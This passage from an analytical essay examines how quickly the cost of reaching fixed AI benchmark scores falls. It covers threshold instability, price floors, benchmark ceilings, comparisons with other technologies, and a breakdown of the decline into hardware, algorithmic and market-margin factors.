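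| Epoch AI (2025) | Per token, six benchmarks | November 2021–February 2025 | 9 to 900, median about 50 |
| Erol and colleagues | Per correct answer, above a floor | To early 2025 | 3.2 and 24.5 |
| WeirdML | Per task | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | 33 to 146 |
| Aider Polyglot | Running the benchmark | About a year, to mid-2025 | 31 to 3,200 |
| Ghauri | Per ARC-AGI-1 task | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 300 |
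| CatalystNeuro | Per task | Year to August 2026 | 30 |
| Zhu | Per token, adjusted for quality | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 |

These rates lead to very different forecasts. An answer that costs $1 today would cost 3.6 cents in two years if the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, 0.6 cents if it fell 13-fold a year, and 0.04 cents if it fell 50-fold a year.

*The Price of Progress* gives three reasons why its rates of decline are lower than those Epoch AI reported in 2025. It measures the cost of running the benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It starts in April 2024, so it misses the earliest price falls, which may have been unusually fast. It also includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

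The point about extra tokens holds for that comparison, but price per token doesn't always fall faster than evaluation cost. Zhu's cheapest prices per token fell about twofold a year while Roodman's evaluation costs fell much faster, possibly because newer models need far fewer tokens to reach an old score. The GPQA Diamond example fits this explanation. Even at 10 cents per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys only 4,000 tokens, and at $1 per million it buys 400.

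Zhu's data include a price per completed task and don't establish that it fell, but Zhu accepts that they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. The token counts behind that price come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Epoch AI's data.

Leaving out 2023 can't explain why *The Price of Progress* found slower price declines, because the fastest declines in Epoch AI's 2025 data came later. In that data, the 11 of 21 trends that begin by June 2023 show prices falling 9- to 77-fold a year. The five that begin in May or June 2024 show falls of roughly 180- to 900-fold a year, and all five lie entirely within the period that *The Price of Progress* covers.

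The age of the score explains more. Those five trends each last less than nine months, so they cover only the period just after a model set the threshold, when Roodman and Bye found the steepest falls. The trends that begin in 2023 or earlier also include slower months. The price of GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond fell almost 300-fold in the first 14 months, then hardly moved for the next seven.

Age may also explain the gap between high and low scores in *The Price of Progress*. Models reached the low scores first, so the cost of those scores had already fallen most steeply by April 2024, when the high scores were still new. A 31-fold fall for high scores and a 1.7-fold fall for low ones is roughly what one would expect if only age mattered. The data don't show whether difficulty has a separate effect, because the hardest scores are nearly always the newest.

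The choice of models and providers makes a smaller difference. Including only frontier models raised the estimated rate of decline by about 40% on GPQA Diamond and 70% on AIME. *The Price of Progress* uses the cheapest provider's price for each model, while Epoch AI's 2025 analysis used the developer's price or the median across providers. Buyers who can't switch to the cheapest provider, or who care about speed, will see prices fall more slowly than either analysis found.

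The best-supported estimate is that the cost of actually running a benchmark falls about 5- to 13-fold a year. Two separate analyses of many models support this range, though both use Epoch AI's benchmark results. The rates in the hundreds describe real price falls, but these were short and began when models had first reached the score.

### Comparison with other technologies

Roodman and Bye write that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology they examined. They estimate that the fall in cost is four times faster than for DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing, 18 times faster than for lithium batteries and 54 times faster than for electricity.

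These multiples compare logarithmic rates. "18 times faster" doesn't mean that the annual factor for AI is 18 times as large. It means that batteries took 18 times as long to get cheaper by the same factor. TechSpot's figures confirm this reading: battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is 1.15-fold a year, and 18 years at that rate come to about 13-fold. The other multiples can be converted in the same way:

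| Technology | Period | Fall per year | Time to get ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold | 11 months |
| DNA sequencing | More than 20 years | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.5-fold | 5.4 years |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.15-fold | 16 years |
| Electricity | Century to 1973 | 1.05-fold | 48 years |

The AI data cover three years, plus estimates for earlier years, while the series for other technologies cover decades. An average over decades hides short bursts of rapid decline, so the fairest comparison would be with each technology's three years of fastest decline. TechSpot also points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

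The AI series also adds a new score whenever models reach a higher one, and the cost of that score starts high and then falls steeply. The electricity series tracks the price of the same product throughout. A fairer comparison might use only scores that are about two years old, whose cost falls 4.7-fold a year. On the logarithmic scale, that is still more than twice as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and over three times as fast as the fall in the cost of computing.

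Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect basis for comparing AI with other technologies, and AI's rank among them depends on the measure. At Zhu's rate of 1.7-fold a year, AI would be getting cheaper slightly faster than computing did, but more slowly than DNA sequencing did.

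## Whether the measure escapes benchmark ceilings

An accuracy score can't show a thirteenfold improvement every year, because it soon runs out of room. The claim that cost can do so rests on a short argument:

1. A score can't go above 100%, and errors in the answer key often put the practical ceiling lower.
2. Cost has no such limit. It can fall to a tenth, then to a hundredth, and on a logarithmic scale each tenfold fall is an equally large step.
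3. A threshold below the ceiling keeps its meaning after the best models pass it. A model either reaches 86% on MMLU or doesn't, whatever the record is.
4. So the cost of that threshold can keep falling, and keep recording improvement, after the record has stopped rising.

The cost of a fixed score can keep falling even when the best models are near a benchmark's ceiling, as the 200-fold fall in the price of 86% on MMLU shows. It doesn't follow that the cost will go on falling, that anyone can measure the rate precisely, or that the best models are still getting better.

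### Unstable thresholds

GPQA Diamond scores have a standard error of about 3 points, so whether a model reaches a threshold is less clear-cut than the argument assumes. When Epoch AI compared 33 of its results with those of Artificial Analysis for the same models, the scores differed by 2.9 points on average.

Errors of that size can change the annual factor a great deal. These are the models that set successive low prices on GPQA Diamond from May 2024, with the threshold at 53% and at 55%:

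| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score | Counts at 53% | Counts at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 53% | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | $2.19 | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | $0.48 | 57% | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 | 62% | No | Yes |

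With a score threshold of 53%, the fitted price falls about 880-fold a year, a trend Epoch AI published as 900-fold. At 55%, it falls about 240-fold a year. The higher threshold excludes GPT-4o and Phi 4, and it adds two models that were left out at 53% because Phi 4 was already cheaper.

Phi 4 matters most, and it scored exactly 53%, the minimum to qualify. If it had scored one point lower, or about two questions out of 198, and the threshold had stayed at 53%, the fit would have given roughly 150-fold a year. The fastest rate in Epoch AI's analysis therefore depends on a difference much smaller than the error in the scores.

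Those scores are from the middle of the scale. The MMLU thresholds in Epoch AI's data are closer to the ceiling, and a single point makes a large difference there too. The price fell about 16-fold a year at 86% and about 36-fold a year at 87%. The rates differ mainly because the series for 87% starts eight months later. At 88%, the series would include at most three models, which is too few to fit a rate.

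Models' scores also cluster near the top of a benchmark. For a model whose true score on GPQA Diamond is 94%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.7 points in a single run of the 198 questions. That is smaller than the error in the middle of the scale, but the top ten models on Vals AI's list scored within 2.3 points of each other, so chance partly determines which of them reach a 94% threshold.

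Near a benchmark's ceiling, a small increase in the threshold can also require a much better model. On the logit scale, the step from 94% to 96% is about five times as large as the step from 53% to 55%.

Thresholds well below the ceiling are safer, and averaging over many of them reduces the effect of any one borderline model. But the same few cheap models appear at many thresholds, which limits the benefit of averaging. Epoch AI's 21 trends, for example, have only five different models among them as endpoints.

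### Floors on cost

Those five models cost nearly the same. The 21 trends start at prices between $2 and $60 per million tokens, and all end between $0.07 and $0.18. Six end with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model that cost $0.07 in October 2024. No model in the data undercut it in the next four months. It scored 75% on MMLU, but it was also the cheapest option for a buyer who needed only 44%.

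The cost of reaching a fixed score seems to have a floor, at least for a while. The cost of answering a question depends on how many tokens the model uses, how much computation it does per token, and how much the provider charges for that computation. Each has some practical limit.

The cost of answering a question can't fall below the cost of reading it. If a question and its four options take 250 tokens, reading them at $0.07 per million tokens costs $0.0000175. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.0004 per question, only about 23 times as much. If that cost kept falling 13-fold a year, it would reach the cost of reading in about 15 months. After that, it could fall only as fast as the price of a token.

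The model also has to be large enough to pass. A larger model does more computation for each token, which tends to raise its price. *Observations about LLM inference pricing*, an online post, finds that size predicts price fairly well on DeepInfra, a company that runs open-weight models for customers. A model presumably has to be some minimum size to hold the knowledge needed for graduate-level chemistry, but nobody knows what that size is. GPT-3, whose score set the 43.9% threshold on MMLU, has 175 billion parameters, but by September 2024 a Llama model with 3 billion scored 64%.

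The provider's own cost also limits how far prices can fall. According to the post, competition should push prices towards marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. A rival can undercut a price well above that level and still make money. Once the margin is gone, prices can fall further only if the computation gets cheaper.

Some providers charge less than their costs, and a few models are free. *The Price of Progress* excluded models listed at $0, treating them as company promotions. Some such adjustment was necessary because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and once a free model reached a given benchmark score, the lowest price for that score could fall no further. Cost on a logarithmic scale therefore has no lowest value only if prices of zero are excluded.

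### Floors and launch premiums

Costs fall more slowly for older scores, which could mean that those costs are approaching a floor. Roodman and Bye suggest instead that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

If the decline slows because the cost is nearing a floor, it should slow when the cost is already low, however long that takes, and eventually stop. If it slows because a price premium is fading, it should slow soon after launch, even when the cost is still far from any floor. It should also slow less for open-weight models, whose developers have little power to charge extra.

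The cost of matching a score first reached two years ago still falls 4.7-fold a year, so it isn't at a floor. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a post that tracked the lowest prices at different levels of MMLU performance, also gives some support for a premium. Among models with open licences, prices fell less than among all models and at more similar rates across those levels, as one would expect if much of the steep early decline came from closed models losing a premium.

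*The Price of Progress* found that high scores on GPQA Diamond got cheaper faster than low ones, even among open-weight models alone. Prices fell only slightly faster for closed models. A fading premium therefore can't explain all of the difference between high and low scores.

Part of the early decline occurs because the first model to reach a score is usually a large one built to be good at many things, and its developer can soon release a smaller model that matches it on a particular test. GPT-4o reached 79% on MATH-500 in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini 66 days later, with the same score, at $0.26. This 29-fold fall came from a single developer's models, although pressure from competitors may have been a reason for the release.

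The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of a floor, because it probably reflects mostly what happens in the first months after a model reaches a score. The narrow range of final prices in Epoch AI's data is better evidence, but only for price per token in early 2025. Cost per question can fall further if models use fewer tokens. Because a premium can disappear only once, following the same thresholds for another few years would help settle whether there is a floor.

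### How thresholds age

Epoch AI uses record scores as thresholds, so a saturated benchmark provides hardly any new ones. The highest MMLU threshold with a published trend is 87%, only about six points below the rough ceiling of 93.5%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 87% in November 2023. MMLU can still show how cheap 2023-level performance has become, but it can't provide a threshold that represents the best models of 2026.

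The lack of new thresholds also lowers the average rate. Suppose a benchmark has thresholds spread evenly over the past two years, and the cost of reaching each one initially falls 75-fold a year. That rate slows steadily, on a logarithmic scale, to 4.7-fold a year after two years and then stays there. The average across the thresholds is about 19-fold a year. If no model sets a new record for a year, the average drops to about 7-fold, and after two years without a record it is 4.7-fold. In this example, the average drops only because the thresholds get older, not because the economics of AI change.

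A slower decline in the cost of reaching a given score on an old benchmark isn't good evidence that AI is getting cheaper more slowly. A fair comparison over time would have to use score thresholds of the same age, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

Escaping a benchmark's ceiling means moving to harder tests. CatalystNeuro's analysis uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and gives 34% of the weight to agentic tasks, which require many steps. According to CatalystNeuro, the cost of reaching one score level on this index fell 56-fold in under six months, from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August. The best model in August scored 63.1, so the index still had room for higher thresholds.

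A harder test helps only until models saturate it too. An index that averages test scores presumably has a ceiling as well. Artificial Analysis can delay the problem by replacing old tests with new ones, but then the same score no longer represents the same performance, and someone has to rescore the old models. For instance, CatalystNeuro gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 37.4 under the August 2026 version of the index, not the score it received at launch.

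Joining the series from different tests is also difficult. Answering an MMLU question and completing a coding task are different units of work, so one can compare how fast their costs fall but can't combine the costs into one series. Zhu's single capability scale avoids this problem, but the distances on it depend on which benchmarks it includes.

### Before a model reaches the score

C(s, t) is undefined until some model reaches the score s. CatalystNeuro, for example, wanted to know how often scientists reuse data from a public archive, which meant having a model read about 10,000 papers. In August 2026 that cost a little over $100 with a sufficiently capable model, while in March it would have cost several thousand dollars. A year earlier, the capability was "not available at any price".

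A cost series for this capability would start at several thousand dollars and fall to about $100. It would leave out the change from impossible to possible, which the project depended on. Nor can one calculate the size of that change, because there was no earlier cost to compare against.

Erol and colleagues fill this gap with an expert's fee, which works when an expert could do the task and has a known hourly rate. The fee works less well for tasks that no one can do, or that no one would have paid a person to do, such as reading 10,000 papers.

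In a series without human prices, each new threshold has to begin with a frontier score, because somebody must build a model that reaches the score, usually at a high cost, before anyone can track how that cost falls. By definition, then, cost can't completely replace the frontier score.

### Bounded and unbounded metrics

A ceiling also affects how cheap models compare with the best ones. If the best model is stuck near 95%, a cheap model can close most of the gap just by continuing to improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that models with small budgets would eventually approach the performance of the best. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the same three researchers, showed that this depends on the measure of performance.

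They compare two developers. One spends the same amount on training every year, and the other spends more each year. Both benefit from better hardware and better methods, so the effective computation available to both grows exponentially, but it grows faster for the second. Let P be performance as a function of effective computation, and let both start with K₀. After t years, the gap between them is

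P(bᵗK₀) − P(aᵗK₀), where b > a > 1

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every such a, b and K₀, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They assume that P is smooth and never falls as computation increases.

Every metric with an upper bound is meek, meaning that the difference between two developers' performance approaches zero. Each developer's performance keeps rising or stays level, and neither can pass the bound. Since both amounts of computation grow without limit, both performances approach the same limit, which is the lowest number that P never exceeds. A percentage score has an upper bound, so the cheap model eventually catches up on any test scored this way.

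A metric without an upper bound may behave differently. If performance rises with the logarithm of computation, the gap is t × (log b − log a), which grows every year. The gap stays constant if the metric grows exactly as fast as log log K, the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which grows very slowly. For metrics that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the metric grows even more slowly than log log K.

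Many bounded metrics have an unbounded counterpart that measures the same models. Accuracy per step, for example, can't pass 100%, but the length of task that a model can finish has no such limit. Suppose that one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. Their accuracy differs by less than one point, but the second model makes a tenth as many errors. If every step has to succeed, the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing one of about 693.

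Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. They take an earlier METR estimate that it doubles every seven months, and assume that a developer with a fixed budget moves along the same trend about 0.55 times as fast. Their formulas give these gaps, counted from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023:

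| Gap between the frontier and the fixed budget | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 10 hours | 1,300 hours |
| Success rate on one-hour tasks | 33 points | 7 points |

Both rows describe the same two developers. By the eighth year, the fixed-budget developer has nearly caught up on one-hour tasks but is much further behind in time horizon than before. The researchers present these as stylised estimates rather than forecasts. The convergence depends on continued shared progress in hardware or methods, without which the fixed-budget developer would stop improving.

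They extend the argument to the computation used to answer a question, which is closer to what C(s, t) measures. A buyer with a fixed amount to spend per question gets more computation for it each year. On a test with a maximum score, that buyer eventually scores almost as well as one who keeps spending more. When cheap models are reported to score within a few points of the best, the small gap is therefore partly due to the test's maximum score.

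Benchmark ceilings don't explain the fall in cost at a fixed score, or at least not most of it. Four of Epoch AI's 21 trends use Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers and the site turns their votes into ratings with no fixed maximum. The price of reaching a given rating fell about 10- to 240-fold a year, which is within the 9- to 900-fold range for tests scored in percentages. A fixed level of performance gets cheaper as efficiency improves, whether or not the scale goes any higher.

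Under the same assumptions about growth, a shrinking gap in scores can be misleading. If a developer with a fixed budget progresses 0.55 times as fast as the frontier, it takes 3.6 years to match the frontier's first two years of progress and 7.3 years to match the first four. The delay grows with each new level, even though the gap on any percentage score eventually closes.

Cost on a logarithmic scale is an unbounded metric, but its usefulness depends on what the buyer wants. Someone who spends $1,000 a year on a fixed amount of work saves $923 a year if the cost falls 13-fold in the first year. The next 13-fold fall saves only another $71, and all later ones together can't save more than $6. Later falls can matter more to a buyer who does more work as the price drops, as CatalystNeuro did when it could afford to have a model read all 10,000 papers instead of a sample.

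The cost of a fixed score can keep falling after benchmark scores have stopped rising, at least until it reaches a floor. But it can't show which of two models is more capable once both reach the highest score the benchmark can usefully record, because the threshold can't be set any higher. If the price of 86% on MMLU fell another thousandfold, it would still be the price of matching GPT-4's 2023 score.

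## How much of the price fall is better technology

The cost of a fixed score is what a customer pays, so it can fall without any improvement in technology. The price of one answer is the product of three things:

price of an answer = computation needed × cost of each unit of computation × markup

The markup is the seller's price divided by the seller's cost, so it is above 1 when the seller makes a profit and below 1 when the seller takes a loss. Annual changes multiply in the same way. For example, the price falls 4.5-fold a year if the computation needed falls 3-fold, the cost of each unit of computation falls 1.5-fold, and the markup stays the same.

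In a 2024 post for Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller contrasts language models with personal computers. The cost of computers fell predictably, largely because chips improved steadily. The price of running a language model is much harder to forecast because it depends on several independent factors.

### Why prices fall

Newer chips make each unit of computation cheaper. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation. But Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times the P100's, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computation.

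The computation needed to run a model depends mostly on how many parameters it uses for each token. In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that both the arithmetic and the data a chip must fetch from memory grow in proportion to that number. Smaller models are therefore cheaper to run. One way to make a small model perform like a larger one is distillation, which means training it on the larger model's outputs.

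A mixture-of-experts model has many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. *The Price of Progress* finds that by November 2025 these models made up much of the price-performance frontier among open-weight models, except at the lowest scores, where ordinary models, which use all their parameters for every token, were still the cheapest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer.

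Better serving software gets more answers out of the same chip, for example by reusing intermediate results or by storing parameters less precisely (quantization). A February 2026 blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that such gains have a ceiling, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a parameter can't take up less than one bit. Reasoning models can also learn to reach an answer with less intermediate text, which lowers the cost of each answer even if the price per token stays the same.

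The remaining causes change the markup. Competition between providers lowers the markup on open-weight models, which puts pressure on developers of closed models with similar scores to lower their prices too. A company can also set its markup below 1 if investors cover its losses.

Developers of closed models rarely change the price of an existing model. *The Price of Progress* found only one such change in its data. Prices mostly fall when a new model comes out, and that model may be cheaper because it needs less computation, because the developer accepts less profit, or both.

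### Separating competition, hardware and algorithms

*The Price of Progress* separates better technology from shrinking markups by assuming that open-weight models sell at close to cost. If so, their prices fall only because technology improves, and if prices across all models fall faster, the difference comes from shrinking markups. The study then divides the open-weight rate by the fall in hardware prices and calls the result algorithmic progress.

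| Annual factor, frontier models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic progress (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for 70% of the price fall on GPQA Diamond and just under half on AIME. These shares include the effects of distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts designs and serving software, as well as any error in the hardware figure and any change in open-weight markups.

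The two estimates of algorithmic progress agree closely, but the competition terms differ. This is odd because a provider charges the same price per token for a chemistry question as for a maths problem. Unless the two frontiers contain quite different models, competition should have lowered both costs by about the same factor. Closed models may have improved faster at mathematics, for instance by learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. That would be technical progress, but this method counts it as competition.

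The difference could also be due to chance. If the estimates for all models and for open-weight models were independent, the 90% interval for the competition term would run from about 0.4 to 3.4 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.8 to 8 on AIME. The samples overlap, so these intervals are probably too wide, but the data give little reason to prefer 2.5 over 1.15.

An outside experiment gives only some support to the estimate of roughly threefold algorithmic progress a year. *The Price of Progress* compares that estimate with the experiment's 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on fixed hardware. But that gain was for 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year if spread over two years.

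The earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues is more useful because it compares prices of old and new models collected at about the same time, in mid-2025, when providers could run all of them on current chips. Among open-weight models, a regression on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) gave a 3- to 4-fold yearly fall. Using only the record low prices in each score range gave a fall of about 12-fold. These are prices per token, so they don't reflect any change in the number of tokens per answer.

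*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the threefold rate and attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a bigger model. The post gives no measurements to support this, and its writer says they are not an expert. On this account, the fall in cost would slow if the largest models stopped improving.

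### Whether open-weight prices track cost

The method works even if open-weight models sell above cost, as long as their markup stays constant, because a constant markup doesn't affect the rate at which prices fall. Suppose the cheapest providers charged 50% above cost in April 2024 and 10% above cost in November 2025. That change alone would lower prices about 1.2-fold a year, and the estimate of algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond would drop from 3.2-fold to about 2.6-fold a year.

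Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price on offer for each model because the companies that develop open-weight models often charge much more for them than other providers do. This also reduces the effect of some providers charging more for faster answers. When a reader questioned this, the researchers agreed that many providers still set prices with fast answers in mind.

Open-weight models must also improve at the same rate as closed ones. *The Price of Progress* puts them a few months to a year behind, and an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A constant lag would delay each price without changing how fast prices fall. But if open-weight models are catching up, their prices fall faster than the technology as a whole improves.

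A bigger concern is that open-weight models supply most of the low- and mid-cost options on the GPQA Diamond frontier, while closed models have the highest scores, whose cost fell fastest. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from the difference in scores, and the method would again count that part as competition.

### Why the typical open-weight model barely got cheaper

The threefold estimate applies only to models on the price-performance frontier. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the cost at a given score fell 1.2-fold a year. The 90% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4, so the data are also compatible with a rise in cost. Dividing 1.2 by the hardware factor gives 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got worse.

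A new model that writes long reasoning can cost more than an old one with the same GPQA Diamond score and still be better value, because it does better at other tasks. But Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap between record-setting and ordinary models on MMLU-Pro and couldn't fully explain it. Adding a coding test to their regression didn't help explain it.

The rule for choosing the frontier sample also tends to produce a fall, because it removes many of the expensive new models. Even if developers picked prices at random from an unchanging range, the record low would keep falling as more models came out, though more and more slowly. The record low is still the right number for a buyer, because somebody offers that price. As a measure of technology, it describes the best models for one test, while the 1.2-fold rate describes the typical model.

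### Chip performance per dollar

The hardware factor of 1.43 comes from an older estimate by Epoch AI that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. *The Price of Progress* treats this as a 30% fall in price, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.43. But if a dollar buys 30% more computation, the factor is 1.30. With that figure, algorithmic progress would be 3.5-fold on GPQA Diamond and 3.6-fold on AIME.

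The mistake happens to bring the number close to a newer estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Using 1.49 gives algorithmic progress of about 3.1-fold on both tests.

The older hardware estimate compares leading chips and includes each chip's share of the server around it, while the newer one covers the chip or module alone and gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. Servers account for about 60% of the cost of owning a large data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the other 40% didn't get cheaper per unit of computation, a 49% improvement would lower the total cost by a factor of only 1.25 a year.

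Chip performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips sold in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those sold in 2024. *The Price of Progress* covers April 2024 to November 2025, so a hardware factor of 1.49 may be too low for that period. A factor of 1.91 would leave 2.4-fold algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond, but the 2.4-fold figure is probably too low because providers also run models on older chips.

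Chip prices also include a markup. In late 2025, a dollar bought 2.5 times as much peak computation on Google's TPU v6e as on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners but what Nvidia charges its customers. *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Nvidia's gross margin rose by 15 to 20 percentage points over several years. A rising margin makes chip technology appear to improve more slowly than it does.

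Peak performance can also understate how useful a chip is for language models. Epoch AI's measure does not rate a chip higher for doing twice as many operations at half the precision, though providers can use lower precision to serve models more cheaply. *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. Some of the progress that the decomposition attributes to algorithms may therefore come from better hardware.

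### Investors and losses

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices would partly reflect subsidies. Lehr suggested adding the companies' operating losses to the price.

Some subsidies wouldn't show up as operating losses. A provider of an open-weight model pays nothing towards training it, and a distilled model may be cheap only because someone paid to train a larger one. A cloud company could also rent chips cheaply to an AI developer it has invested in, so that the developer would look profitable while the cloud company bore the cost. If prices left out a growing share of the full cost in these ways, they would fall even without technical progress.

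The best evidence on operating losses is Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, call it the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the latest results:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
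|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Even with those costs included, prices about 3% higher would have covered the third-quarter loss. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

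Lehr's correction would hardly change Anthropic's recent prices. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to *The finances of AI*. Its revenue was 1.7 times that, enough to cover the cost of serving customers even if all of that spending went to serving them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up about $10 billion of investors' money, less than its third-quarter revenue.

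The hidden subsidies are harder to rule out. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also finance the company or sell it computing power. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the filing doesn't disclose how much Anthropic pays each of them. Anthropic's accounts also don't show whether OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Luna above cost.

A subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it grows as a share of cost, and a shrinking subsidy slows the fall. If a company always charges half its cost, its prices fall exactly as fast as its costs. For subsidy alone to explain a tenfold fall, a company that once charged its full cost would have to end up charging a tenth of it.

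### How much a shrinking margin can explain

Lower profit margins can also explain only a limited fall in price. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, takes the 85% margin from the filing. That figure must leave out much of the company's spending, because the adjusted operating margin is 15%. If 85% of a price is profit over the cost of serving the model, the price is 6.7 times that cost and can fall 6.7-fold before the seller loses money on each answer.

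This also limits how much launch premiums can explain. These are the extra that Roodman and Bye think sellers can charge for a new level of performance. Suppose the annual fall slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years. The cost then falls about 350-fold in total, compared with 22-fold if it fell 4.7-fold each year. A fading premium could explain the whole difference only if sellers started by charging 16 times their own costs, a 94% margin, and ended with no profit. Some sellers may start that high, but with a starting margin of 85%, the premium would explain at most about two thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

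Gundlach and colleagues saw signs by mid-2025 that the gains from competition were running out. Prices across all models had begun to fall more slowly, at rates closer to those for open-weight models.

### Chip shortages in 2026

During 2026 the price of renting chips rose, while the cost of a fixed score kept falling. 潘 reports that the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand prices by about 30% in June and Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of chips by about 20% in July. A shortage of memory was one cause. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius announced another rise of 17% to 21% for October.

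Old chips also became more expensive to rent. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that the hourly rent for an H100, released in 2022, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. The chip hadn't changed, so the whole rise came from supply and demand.

These rents are hard to measure. In mid-October, the transaction price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised price was 29% higher, a gap almost as large as a year's improvement in hardware by the older estimate.

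Yet CatalystNeuro found a 56-fold fall in the cost of one capability level between February and August 2026. Cheaper rented chips can't explain that. Sellers must have needed less computation per task, accepted smaller margins, or used chips they owned or had rented earlier at lower prices. Giving up an 85% margin would lower prices by much less than 56-fold, so much of the fall probably came from using less computation.

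Anthropic's results show how a seller's margin can hide a change in the cost of computation. The company attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to compute bought at short notice, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. In the same quarter, contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Customers paid less while computation cost more, and the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%.

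### When a price series measures technical progress

A long price series is the safest guide to how much of the fall is better technology, because markups can't keep falling forever. If an 85% margin disappears, the price falls 6.7-fold. That multiplies the annual rate of decline by 44 if it happens over six months, but by only 1.9 if it is spread over three years. If the seller went further and charged half its cost, the total effect would be 13-fold, or about 2.4-fold a year over three years.

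If the cost of a score falls 13-fold a year for three years, removing the effect of that extreme change in markup would leave a fall of 5.5-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49 to account for better chips leaves about 3.7-fold a year from needing less computation. This is close to the decomposition's threefold estimate and doesn't assume that open-weight models sell at cost, though it depends on the 85% figure being a reasonable guide to margins elsewhere.

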